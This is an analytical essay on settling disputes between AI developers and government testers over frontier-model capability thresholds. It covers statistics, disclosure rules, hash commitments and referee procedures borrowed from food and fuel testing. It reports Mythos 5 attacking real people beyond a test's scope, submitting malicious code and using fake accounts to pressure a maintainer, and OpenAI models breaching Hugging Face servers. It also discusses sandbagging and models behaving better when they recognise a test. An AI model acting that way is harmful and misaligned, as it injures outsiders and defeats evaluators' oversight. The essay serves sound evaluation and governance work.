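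A result can be biased in either direction if the model recognises that it is being tested. In 89% of its runs in an AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. OpenAI could object that the attacks AISI recorded show only how the model acts when it knows a scenario is simulated. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's report on the July incident, recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is a good recommendation because Mythos 5 had wrongly described the real people it was attacking as simulated.

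A model may sandbag a capability test, deliberately failing a dangerous task it could do, so that the tester doesn't detect that it has crossed a threshold. A developer may bring the ability out by training the model further on the task, while an outside tester who can only prompt it may not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities but acknowledges that they may have stronger ones than the company believes. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research. It couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour, because every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

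### Why did the models after Mythos 5 behave better?

The July tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainers rejected the code, and AISI found no real harm. The models that followed Mythos 5 behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret the improvement.

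Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. AISI later tested both models on 100 simulated cyber challenges it had built. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8.

The type of test may account for some of this contrast. Mythos 5 often said the attack would harm a real person when AISI asked it directly, yet it continued the attack when allowed to resume the task. In one experiment, AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. A tester who relied on questions would have reached a much more reassuring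 conclusion than one who set long tasks. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is also uncertain, because that model often hit its text limit and might have attacked more often in longer runs.

Both organisations published their analyses on October 23, after sharing findings and giving a few researchers on each side access to the unredacted transcripts. They agree that the newer Claude models attacked far less often. Radar Digital reports that when Anthropic recreated the original run, Mythos 5 started an attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0% to 13% for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

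According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit alignment, because the newer models were also much more aware of being tested. A model that holds back because it suspects it is being tested might not hold back elsewhere. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when AISI asked about the purpose of the exercise. Its successors did both more often.

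These positions are closer than they seem, since Anthropic's "may have contributed" is compatible with AISI's refusal to attribute the change with confidence. AISI's experiment couldn't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show that awareness caused the improvement. A zero score is also ambiguous. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

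Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic's 83% for Mythos 5 is the rate at which the model started attacks in recreations of a single run, while AISI's 60% is the rate at which it tried to deliver malicious code across 100 varied challenges. Both figures may be right, but neither shows how often the model attacks in general.

Experiments that raise or lower a model's awareness of testing and measure the change in its behaviour could narrow the disagreement. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published little on this effect. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But it said little or nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better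 or worse, or by how much. The problem may also get harder, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

### One ability and two definitions

In April 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks treated cyber capabilities differently, and even perfect measurements would not have resolved the difference. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on TLO, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it also met OpenAI's definition of "High". But it triggered nothing under Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of that framework had described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

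Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, so the practical difference was smaller than the formal one. The formal difference would still matter under a conditional halt that relied on each company's own thresholds, because Anthropic had no threshold that Mythos Preview could have crossed, however many times a government tester ran TLO.

Thresholds that do exist can conflict too. OpenAI's "High" level refers to what a model can do, such as automating whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected annual harm as

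*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that one succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust for who has access to the model. They put the additional harm from public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level at about $68 billion a year. To bring it below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that from public access. The inputs are illustrative guesses and the dollar figures could be far off, but the structure explains how one model can cross OpenAI's line and not Google DeepMind's. An unfinished model has no public users, so a harm-based threshold might never apply to it during training unless the rule specifies which release to assume.

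A developer and an outside tester may also interpret the same threshold differently. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, taken "at face value", would cover many existing models, because they already gave "significant help" to the people the threshold described. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. A government tester who applied the literal reading would have reported, from the same evidence, that it had. By August Anthropic had changed the wording.

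### From test scores to biological weapons

In biology, the two sides may accept the same scores and definition but disagree about what the scores imply. Models do well on written questions about laboratory work but may not help a novice do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

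Developers had been more cautious about models from the same period. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as having crossed its lower biology threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High", although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. A developer could cite the trial to argue that such precautions were unnecessary, and a government tester could reply that the trial doesn't justify removing them.

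The tester could reasonably argue that finding no significant difference does not rule out a real one. With 153 people in two groups of about equal size, the trial could easily have missed a true gain of ten percentage points. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by December 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what newer models can do. The developer could answer that the trial, unlike a written test, measured people doing physical work, and that the tester has no comparable evidence of real uplift from the newer models.

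Both might be reading the evidence sensibly, as a simple model of an attack shows. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a chatbot raises a novice's chance of producing a sound plan from 50% to 90%, while the chance of completing all the physical stages stays at 1%. The overall chance rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. That is an 80% relative increase but only 0.4 percentage points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. Whether the help is "significant" depends on how many people might try and how much harm a success would cause. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold in biology, partly because the field has no agreed AI tests for the later stages of an attack.

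Two tests can also disagree because they use different human baselines. Suppose 35% of novices complete a task with a new model, 20% with the tools of 2021, and 30% with the best AI of 2023. The uplift is 15 percentage points against OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only 5 against the 2023 baseline that Anthropic suggests for novel weapons. Another trial could measure all three rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show which baseline the threshold should use.

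### Which disagreements more testing can resolve

Before ordering a re-test, the parties need to know whether they disagree about a measurement or about something else. Otherwise they could spend weeks refining a score that both already accept.

| Cause of the disagreement | Can more testing resolve it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Different checkpoints | Yes | Both sides test the same saved copy |
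| Different tools or token budgets | Mostly | Both sides test at several settings, but the rule must state which setting counts |
| Leaked questions | Yes | Testers write new, private questions of matched difficulty |
| Broken tasks and grading errors | Mostly | People check the tasks and read the transcripts, and agree how to mark cheating |
| Too few attempts | Yes, unless the true rate is very close to the line | Testers run more attempts |
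| Awareness of the test | Partly | Testers vary the model's awareness, but some of it may stay hidden |
| Deliberate underperformance | Partly | Extra training may reveal a hidden ability, but finding none doesn't prove there is none |
| What scores imply about real attacks | Partly | Larger laboratory trials help, but newer models may appear before they finish |
| Safeguards on or off | No | The rule states whether it covers the model or the product |
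| Human baseline for uplift | No | The rule names the tools the comparison group may use |
| Meaning of the threshold | No | The parties agree on a reading, or someone with authority chooses one |

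## What each side must show the other

When a developer and a government tester disagree about a model, they first have to find out why. If they used different token budgets, one line in each report stating the budget could explain much of the gap, provided each side can read the other's report. Disclosure is therefore the first step in resolving any dispute. This step is hard in the United States because the government has classified its threshold and withheld the rules for its reviews.

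### The notice and the reply

No binding international rule specifies what a tester must tell a developer after finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The usual causes of disagreement suggest what each side would need from the other.

| Subject | What the government tester's notice contains | What the developer provides in return |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint tested and the safeguards that were on | Access to that checkpoint without safeguards |
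| Settings | Tools, harness, token budget and number of attempts | Its own elicitation methods, including any extra training |
| Results | Scores and transcripts of every run, including failures | All its own results on the same ability, including unfavourable ones |
| Marking | The scoring rule and the treatment of cheating | Any tasks it considers faulty or thinks the model saw in training |
| Threshold | The exact wording and version, and how the results meet it | Its own reading of the wording, with reasons |

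The transcripts are the most useful item, because scores alone would not have revealed problems like the faulty instructions in AISI's July tests. The notice also has to identify the version of the threshold, since a developer can rewrite its thresholds, as Anthropic did for novel biological weapons between April and August 2026.

Developers have already provided much of what is listed in the right-hand column, though voluntarily. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data from its classifiers. Anthropic changed its defences because of what the testers found.

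A developer will be more reluctant to hand over its elicitation methods, because they are commercially valuable and a leak could help others bring out the same dangerous ability. A disclosure rule could restrict the tester to using them for the dispute.

### A secret threshold

In the United States, a developer may not know where the threshold is. Under President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), federal agencies maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the rest of the system is mostly voluntary, but developers cannot opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result.

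The label does not stop anyone from training a model. But if a conditional halt worked the same way, a developer could receive a finding without knowing the test, the score or the threshold. The developer could submit its own results but would not know whether they addressed the government's case.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before anyone else outside the company received it. The administration finished the framework by its deadline in early August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but did not publish it. The order had not classified the framework, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry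 concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that some in the industry worried that companies the White House had not briefed would stay out of a review they knew little about.

Five Democratic senators suggested a compromise in an August 3 letter, described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked for a public framework and an unclassified explanation of how the government would decide which models are national security risks, with a classified annex if necessary.

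People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing makes sense for a review of releases, but a conditional halt would require access to earlier checkpoints, while training can still be stopped.

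### The records request

On August 7, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules disable the ordinary checks on government because courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and companies cannot know what the government expects of them.

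The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, but the government had redacted nearly all of them. Marcus learned little from it except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still refused to release the key documents. In a letter of October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. According to the accompanying index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated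 July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

One ground for withholding the framework was the national security exemption, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the document later or the official was mistaken. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed by early December.

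Even if Protect Democracy got every record it is seeking, a developer would still lack what it needs to contest a finding, because the group is not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold. Records requests are also slow. According to the Knight Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, more than five times the maximum length of a model review. A developer facing a halt would need its own right to the evidence, with a deadline measured in days.

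American courts require agencies to list each record they withhold and give a reason, without revealing the contents. This kind of index is a useful model for threshold disputes. A government tester could list the evidence it withholds in the same way, with entries such as "transcript of run 14, withheld because it contains a working exploit". The developer would then know how much evidence there was and could challenge individual items.

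### When the tester cannot see the model

Government testers can also lose access to the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AISI test it first. AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June. If the policy already existed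 then, it left AISI enough time to do its own work.

The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, which suggests that AISI has had access to at least one newer OpenAI model, though not necessarily before release. AISI's position in November and December is otherwise unclear.

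AISI's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies and of another government. Testing after release can find problems, but it comes too late to influence a decision about training. A disclosure rule would need a penalty for withholding access. For example, a developer that refused to share a checkpoint could lose the right to rely on its own finding that the checkpoint was below the threshold. The same could apply to a tester that withheld its transcripts without good reason.

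### How much has to stay secret?

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose. Detailed tests of hacking skill can also show attackers what to try.

Both reasons apply to the questions and to transcripts containing working attacks. They apply much less to the wording of the threshold, the token budget or the scoring rule. Knowing that a model must break into a network in four of ten attempts doesn't teach anyone how to do it. A developer that knew the threshold might aim to stay just below it, but developers are supposed to stay below it under a conditional halt. As long as the questions remain secret, the developer would have to limit the model's ability across the whole range of tasks they might cover, or hide that ability. The government could therefore disclose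 the threshold and the rules before testing, and restrict access to only the questions and transcripts.

Some attack evidence can be public too. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Disclosing an incident is easier than publishing a test, because nobody needs to reuse the incident to measure the next model. Still, these reports show that outsiders can examine a dangerous incident in detail within weeks.

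### Cleared staff and special advocates

The simplest way to let a developer contest secret evidence is to give a few of its employees security clearances. They know the model and could quickly spot a poor test harness or a misread transcript. But the government would decide who got a clearance, and could delay or refuse one during a dispute. Citizenship rules would exclude many researchers. A cleared employee also could not describe the evidence to the uncleared colleagues who might be best able to check it. The government would worry that employees who had seen the test questions might help the company train on them, so it might bar those employees from training work for a time.

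Another option is a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents a party at hearings closed to that party and its own lawyers. British courts use special advocates in some national security cases. The advocate generally cannot discuss the secret material with the party they represent. In a dispute over a model, the advocate could not ask the developer's engineers whether a result looked wrong, and so would also need a cleared technical expert.

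British law also provides a partial remedy. Control orders restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, and in 2009 the House of Lords ruled that the government had to tell people under these orders enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. Government testers might similarly tell a developer that its model completed a network attack in four of ten attempts, and list the tools and budget, without naming the software flaws it exploited.

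### Committing to a test without revealing it

A developer may also suspect that the tester changed the questions or the pass mark after seeing the results. The tester can rule this out with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. The procedure has five steps:

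1. Before the test, the tester puts the questions, answers, scoring rule and pass mark into a file, *m*, and generates a long random string, *r*.
2. The tester calculates *h* = SHA-256(*r* + *m*), where + means joining the two together, and sends *h* to the developer and to a third party who records the date.
3. The tester runs the test and reports its finding, keeping *r* and *m* secret.
4. If the developer disputes the finding, the tester shows *r* and *m* to the developer or to a reviewer whom both sides trust.
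5. That person repeats the calculation. If the result equals *h*, the file has not changed since before the test.

This works because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code, or to work backwards from a code to the file. The random string *r* prevents the developer from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a pass mark in whole percentages, the developer could calculate the codes for all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. With a random string of 256 bits added, it would have to try up to 2^256 strings for each percentage.

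The tester can also commit to each question separately and reveal only some of them. If 20 of 200 questions are faulty and the developer chooses 20 at random to inspect, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty question, and the 180 it didn't choose remain secret. The tester has to replace the 20 it reveals, because the developer could train on them.

A matching code proves only that the file is unchanged. The questions may still be unfair, or the tester may have run them badly. A dishonest tester could also commit to several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, so the rules should allow only one registered commitment per test.

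Developers can use the same method. A hash of the checkpoint would let both sides confirm later that they had tested the same model. Both sides could also commit to their results before exchanging them, so that neither could change its results after seeing the other's.

### Testing inside a secure facility

A hash protects the questions before the test, but the tester still has to put them to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. If the developer hands over a copy of the model, the copy could be stolen. The two could instead bring their material to a secure facility, where staff from each side watch the test and neither can take the other's data away. The US framework reportedly includes part of this arrangement, with high-security storage for models and detailed logs of who uses them.

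Without an internet connection, however, the model may appear less capable than it is. The facility would also need enough specialised hardware to run a frontier model through many long attempts. If the government whose finding is in dispute controls the facility, the developer has to trust the government's logs unless it can keep its own copy. Having an independent operator run the site would also avoid this problem.

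## Re-testing a disputed model

If the developer and the government tester still disagree about what the model can do after exchanging their evidence, they can test it again. AI has no standard procedure for this, but food regulators and fuel traders have long had their own, and parts of those would carry over. Because a second test run as loosely as the first would only add another opinion, much of the work comes before anyone runs the model.

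### The steps of a re-test

Suppose a threshold covers models that can "take over a company's network without human help". The developer's team succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the government's team in 6 of 10. A re-test could go as follows:

1. The developer freezes the disputed checkpoint. Both teams and a referee laboratory, which is a third tester that both sides accepted in advance, work from identical copies.
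2. The parties agree in writing what the threshold means. Here they might settle on "completes at least half of a set of simulated networks, with safeguards off, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt".
3. Before any run, they fix the number of attempts, each team's time and computing power, the treatment of cheating and broken tasks, the number of successes that counts as a crossing (the pass mark), and the rule for combining the two teams' results.
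4. The referee draws fresh tasks that neither team has seen and splits them at random into a practice set and a scored set.
5. Each team uses the practice set to bring out as much of the model's ability as it can, then hands its finished set-up to the referee.
6. The referee runs both set-ups on the scored set and marks the results without knowing which team built which.
7. The referee applies the rule from step 3, even if one side now regrets it.

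The parties need to finish step 2 before anyone tests the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise tells testers to write a precise definition of what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they start. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

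The guidance also supports letting the teams work differently in step 5 while one referee marks everything in step 6. Every result should be marked the same way, or the comparison will reflect differences between the markers. Prompts and tools can vary, because each model may need different ones to perform at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record each change and its effect, and to check automatic graders against human judgment on a sample of answers. However, its guidance mainly covers simpler automated tests, and leaves agents, uplift trials and the interpretation of results to other documents.

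Step 4 needs a pool of unused tasks, built and guarded in advance. The US standards agency NIST (2026) started a voluntary programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, and a referee's pool could work in much the same way. The new tasks should also be about as hard as the old ones. In a separate report, NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate each question's difficulty. The statistical model can also separate the sources of variation in the scores, which would help a referee check whether a new set of tasks was unusually easy.

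### How many attempts are enough?

No test of reasonable length can separate a model that succeeds 49% of the time from one that succeeds 51% of the time. The parties therefore choose two rates some distance apart, one low enough that both would accept "not crossed" and one high enough that both would accept "crossed". For a threshold of one half, they might choose 40% and 60%. The number of independent attempts they need is

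*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the lower rate and *p*₁ the higher. *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the parties will tolerate a false alarm at the lower rate and a missed crossing at the higher one. If they accept a 5% chance of each error, both values are 1.645. Both square roots equal 0.490, so the numerator is 1.612. Dividing by 0.2 gives 8.06, and squaring that gives about 65 attempts.

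The pass mark is halfway between 40% and 60%, so 33 or more successes in 65 attempts count as crossing the threshold. A model whose true rate lies between them could land on either side, and the parties have to accept that when they choose the two rates. Narrowing the gap to 45% and 55% with the same error rates would require about 268 attempts.

Equal error rates imply that a false alarm is as bad as a missed crossing. If the parties think a missed crossing is worse, they can lower the pass mark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule for how far to lower it, which was written for release decisions but can also be used for training. If a missed crossing is *L* times as bad as a false alarm, training should continue only if the odds that the model has crossed the threshold are no higher than 1 to *L*.

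In the example, a success is 1.5 times as likely at a true rate of 60% as at 40%, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely at 40% as at 60%, so *k* successes in *n* attempts multiply the odds of a crossing by 1.5^(2*k* − *n*). Suppose the odds were even before the test and missing a crossing is 100 times as bad as stopping training needlessly. If the model succeeds in 26 of 65 attempts, the odds fall to about 1 in 195 and training can continue, but with 27 successes they fall only to about 1 in 86 and training stops.

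| Attempts | Successes that count as a crossing | Missed crossings, if the true rate is 60% | False alarms, if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or more | 17% | 37% |
| 65 | 33 or more | 5% | 5% |
| 65 | 30 or more | 1% | 19% |
| 65 | 27 or more | 0.1% | 45% |
| 130 | 60 or more | Under 0.1% | 9% |

The last two rows use the same cost ratio of 100. At 65 attempts, the rule would stop almost half of the models whose true rate is only 40%. Doubling the attempts cuts these false alarms to 9% without missing more crossings. A cautious pass mark therefore gives the developer a reason to want more testing, and perhaps to pay for it.

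Some developers have already applied a cautious standard to their own models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The figure of 65 assumes that the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't if the model tries each task several times. A model that breaks into one simulated network will probably break into it again, so the second success adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

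1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The parties then need about 195 attempts (39 tasks with five attempts each) to learn as much as they would from 65 tasks with one attempt each. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate, but more exact methods lead to the same conclusion.

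The correlation can be much higher than 0.5. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding, used 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome measured. These imply correlations of roughly 0.12 to 0.95. At the top of that range, 13 repeats gave hardly more information than one. The study measured differences between paired conditions rather than simple success rates, so its numbers are only a rough guide to a threshold test. The parties could estimate the correlation for their own tasks from the practice runs, then set the final number of attempts.

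More repeats cannot make up for too few tasks. However many times the model tries each one, *T* tasks are worth at most *T*/*ρ* independent attempts. If *ρ* is 0.5, matching 65 independent attempts takes at least 33 different tasks, and a single cyber range, such as AISI's 32-step TLO, would be worth at most two attempts. Ten runs on TLO are good evidence of how often the model completes TLO but weak evidence of how it would do on other networks, so a threshold should specify which of these it applies to.

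The parties also have to agree on what counts as one attempt. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has made one attempt. Counting it as a hundred would make a failure look far more conclusive than it is. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing model scores, accounts for repeated attempts by resampling whole tasks with all their repeats when it estimates uncertainty. Treating repeats as independent would make the results look too precise.

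### The referee in food disputes

Under English food law, officials prepare for a re-test when they first take a sample. *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* normally require an officer taking a food sample for analysis to divide it into three parts, giving one to the owner, sending one to a laboratory and keeping the third. If the authorities plan to use the laboratory's result in a prosecution, the officer must send the third part to the Government Chemist when the prosecutor, the court or the accused asks. The officer can refuse the accused's request only if the accused won't pay a requested fee.

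The Government Chemist is a publicly funded official who has acted as the referee in such disputes since 1875. Food businesses can also ask for a referee analysis before any prosecution, for instance when port officials are holding a shipment. According to the Government Chemist's guidance, the usual charge is £250 plus tax, which is typically about 5% of the real cost. Public money covers most of the rest. The work takes a couple of weeks or more.

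The referee laboratory typically tests a sample of nuts for aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, three times on each of three days. It also tests clean material to check for false alarms, and clean material with a known amount of the poison added to check whether its method detects it. An AI referee could do the same with two other models, one known to lack the disputed ability and one known to have it.

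The referee sides with officials in some cases and against them in others. In its review of 2024, the Government Chemist (2025) described a shipment of frozen okra in which the referee measured 0.021 mg/kg of a pesticide. The limit was 0.01, and even the low end of the margin of error, 0.013, exceeded it. In a batch of rice, the referee found too little of another pesticide to report. One dispute over passion fruit ended before the third sample arrived because the official laboratory discovered a calculation error and withdrew its finding.

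In another case, the result depended on the wording of the rule. Melamine bowls released less formaldehyde than the limit in the third and final round of testing, but they still failed because they had released more in the second round than in the first, and the rules forbade any increase. A referee who compared only the final measurement with the limit would have passed them.

Article 35 of EU Regulation 2017/625, in the part titled *Official Controls and Other Official Activities in Member States* (2017), gives a business the right to have another qualified expert review the documents from the first test, at the business's own expense. Officials must also take enough material for a second test if the business asks and it is technically feasible, and member states may let the business request a new analysis by another official laboratory. Officials can still act against an urgent risk in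 the meantime.

Developers and government testers could use both methods in turn to settle a dispute over a model. A reviewer would first spend a few days reading the settings and transcripts from the original tests, looking for broken tasks and arithmetic mistakes like the one in the passion fruit case. If that didn't settle the dispute, the referee would run a full re-test. Sharing the sample would be much easier than with food, because copies of a checkpoint don't deteriorate and a developer can make as many as it likes. In the rice dispute, the referee had so little material that it ran two batches of tests instead of the usual three.

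### How fuel traders settle a disputed test

Fuel traders use a more mathematical procedure from an international standard called ISO 4259. A buyer and a seller often get slightly different results from the same fuel, so the standard starts with how much two competent laboratories' results normally differ. Laboratories test identical samples to estimate this as a figure called the reproducibility, *R*. Single results from two laboratories should differ by more than *R* only about 5% of the time.

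Because of this, a buyer with a single result slightly over the limit cannot be confident that the fuel has failed. For 95% confidence, the result must exceed the limit by more than 0.59*R*. In *Why Precision Data Matters* (Manipuzha, 2026), a marine insurer's surveys officer gives the example of aluminium and silicon particles, which damage ship engines. The limit is 60 mg/kg, but a single result supports a claim only if it is above 72. A result of 65 could easily come from ordinary differences between laboratories.

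ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2025), the public draft of the current edition, sets out the following procedure if the two sides cannot agree:

1. Both laboratories discard their original results.
2. Each runs at least three new tests and calculates an average.
3. If the averages are close enough, the parties compare their joint average with the limit.
4. If the dispute continues, the laboratories compare their methods and equipment.
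5. If that fails too, they bring in a neutral, expert laboratory that both accept, and all three test a common sample.
6. If the three results are close enough, their average decides the matter. If one is too far from the others, the parties leave it out and use the average of the rest.

In the draft's worked example, petrol must have an octane rating of at least 95.0. The seller first measured 95.1 and the buyer 94.7. In the new tests, the seller's average was 95.07 and the buyer's was 94.90. The joint average of 94.985 rounds to 95.0, so the fuel passed. It would have failed without rounding, which is a good reason to settle even such small details before testing.

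The parties can also agree in advance on an acceptable risk of approving fuel that exactly meets the limit. For critical properties, the draft recommends a risk as low as 5%, which means the fuel must test clearly better than the limit. ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2026), the final edition published in June, made this option a formal part of the standard instead of background guidance. This option works much like the lower pass mark for a dangerous AI ability.

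AI testers could borrow most of this, including the fresh results, the comparison of methods and the prior agreement on risk. But they have no published value of *R*, so nobody knows how far apart two competent teams' scores should normally be. Government testers could estimate it by giving the same checkpoint and tasks to several national institutes and comparing their scores. More runs by a single team can't replace this comparison. ISO warns that when results vary much more between laboratories than within each one, repeating the test in one laboratory barely improves the estimate. Similarly, a thousand runs with a poor harness would make a model's score more precise but would not correct for the harness.

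### Why averaging works for fuel and not for capability

Averaging works for fuel tests because a laboratory's random errors are about as likely to be too high as too low, so they tend to cancel out. Errors in testing an AI's capability often understate it, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is and there are fewer ways to make it look more capable.

Averaging the two teams' results rewards the side that tries less hard. Suppose a model can complete 60% of the networks with good elicitation, and the threshold is 50%. The government's team gets the full 60%, while the developer's team, with a poor harness, gets 20%. The average is 40%, so the model passes as safe even though the government's team has shown that it can exceed the threshold. The developer's team could lower the average to 30% by failing every time.

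The fuel procedure's last step would make this worse. If the referee also used a weak harness and got 25%, the government's 60% would be furthest from the other results, so the parties would discard their best measurement.

A better rule is to use the higher of the two valid results. If the threshold is whether a model can do something at all, one valid success is enough, however many times the other team failed. If the threshold is a success rate, such as one half, the referee should use the higher of the two set-ups' rates.

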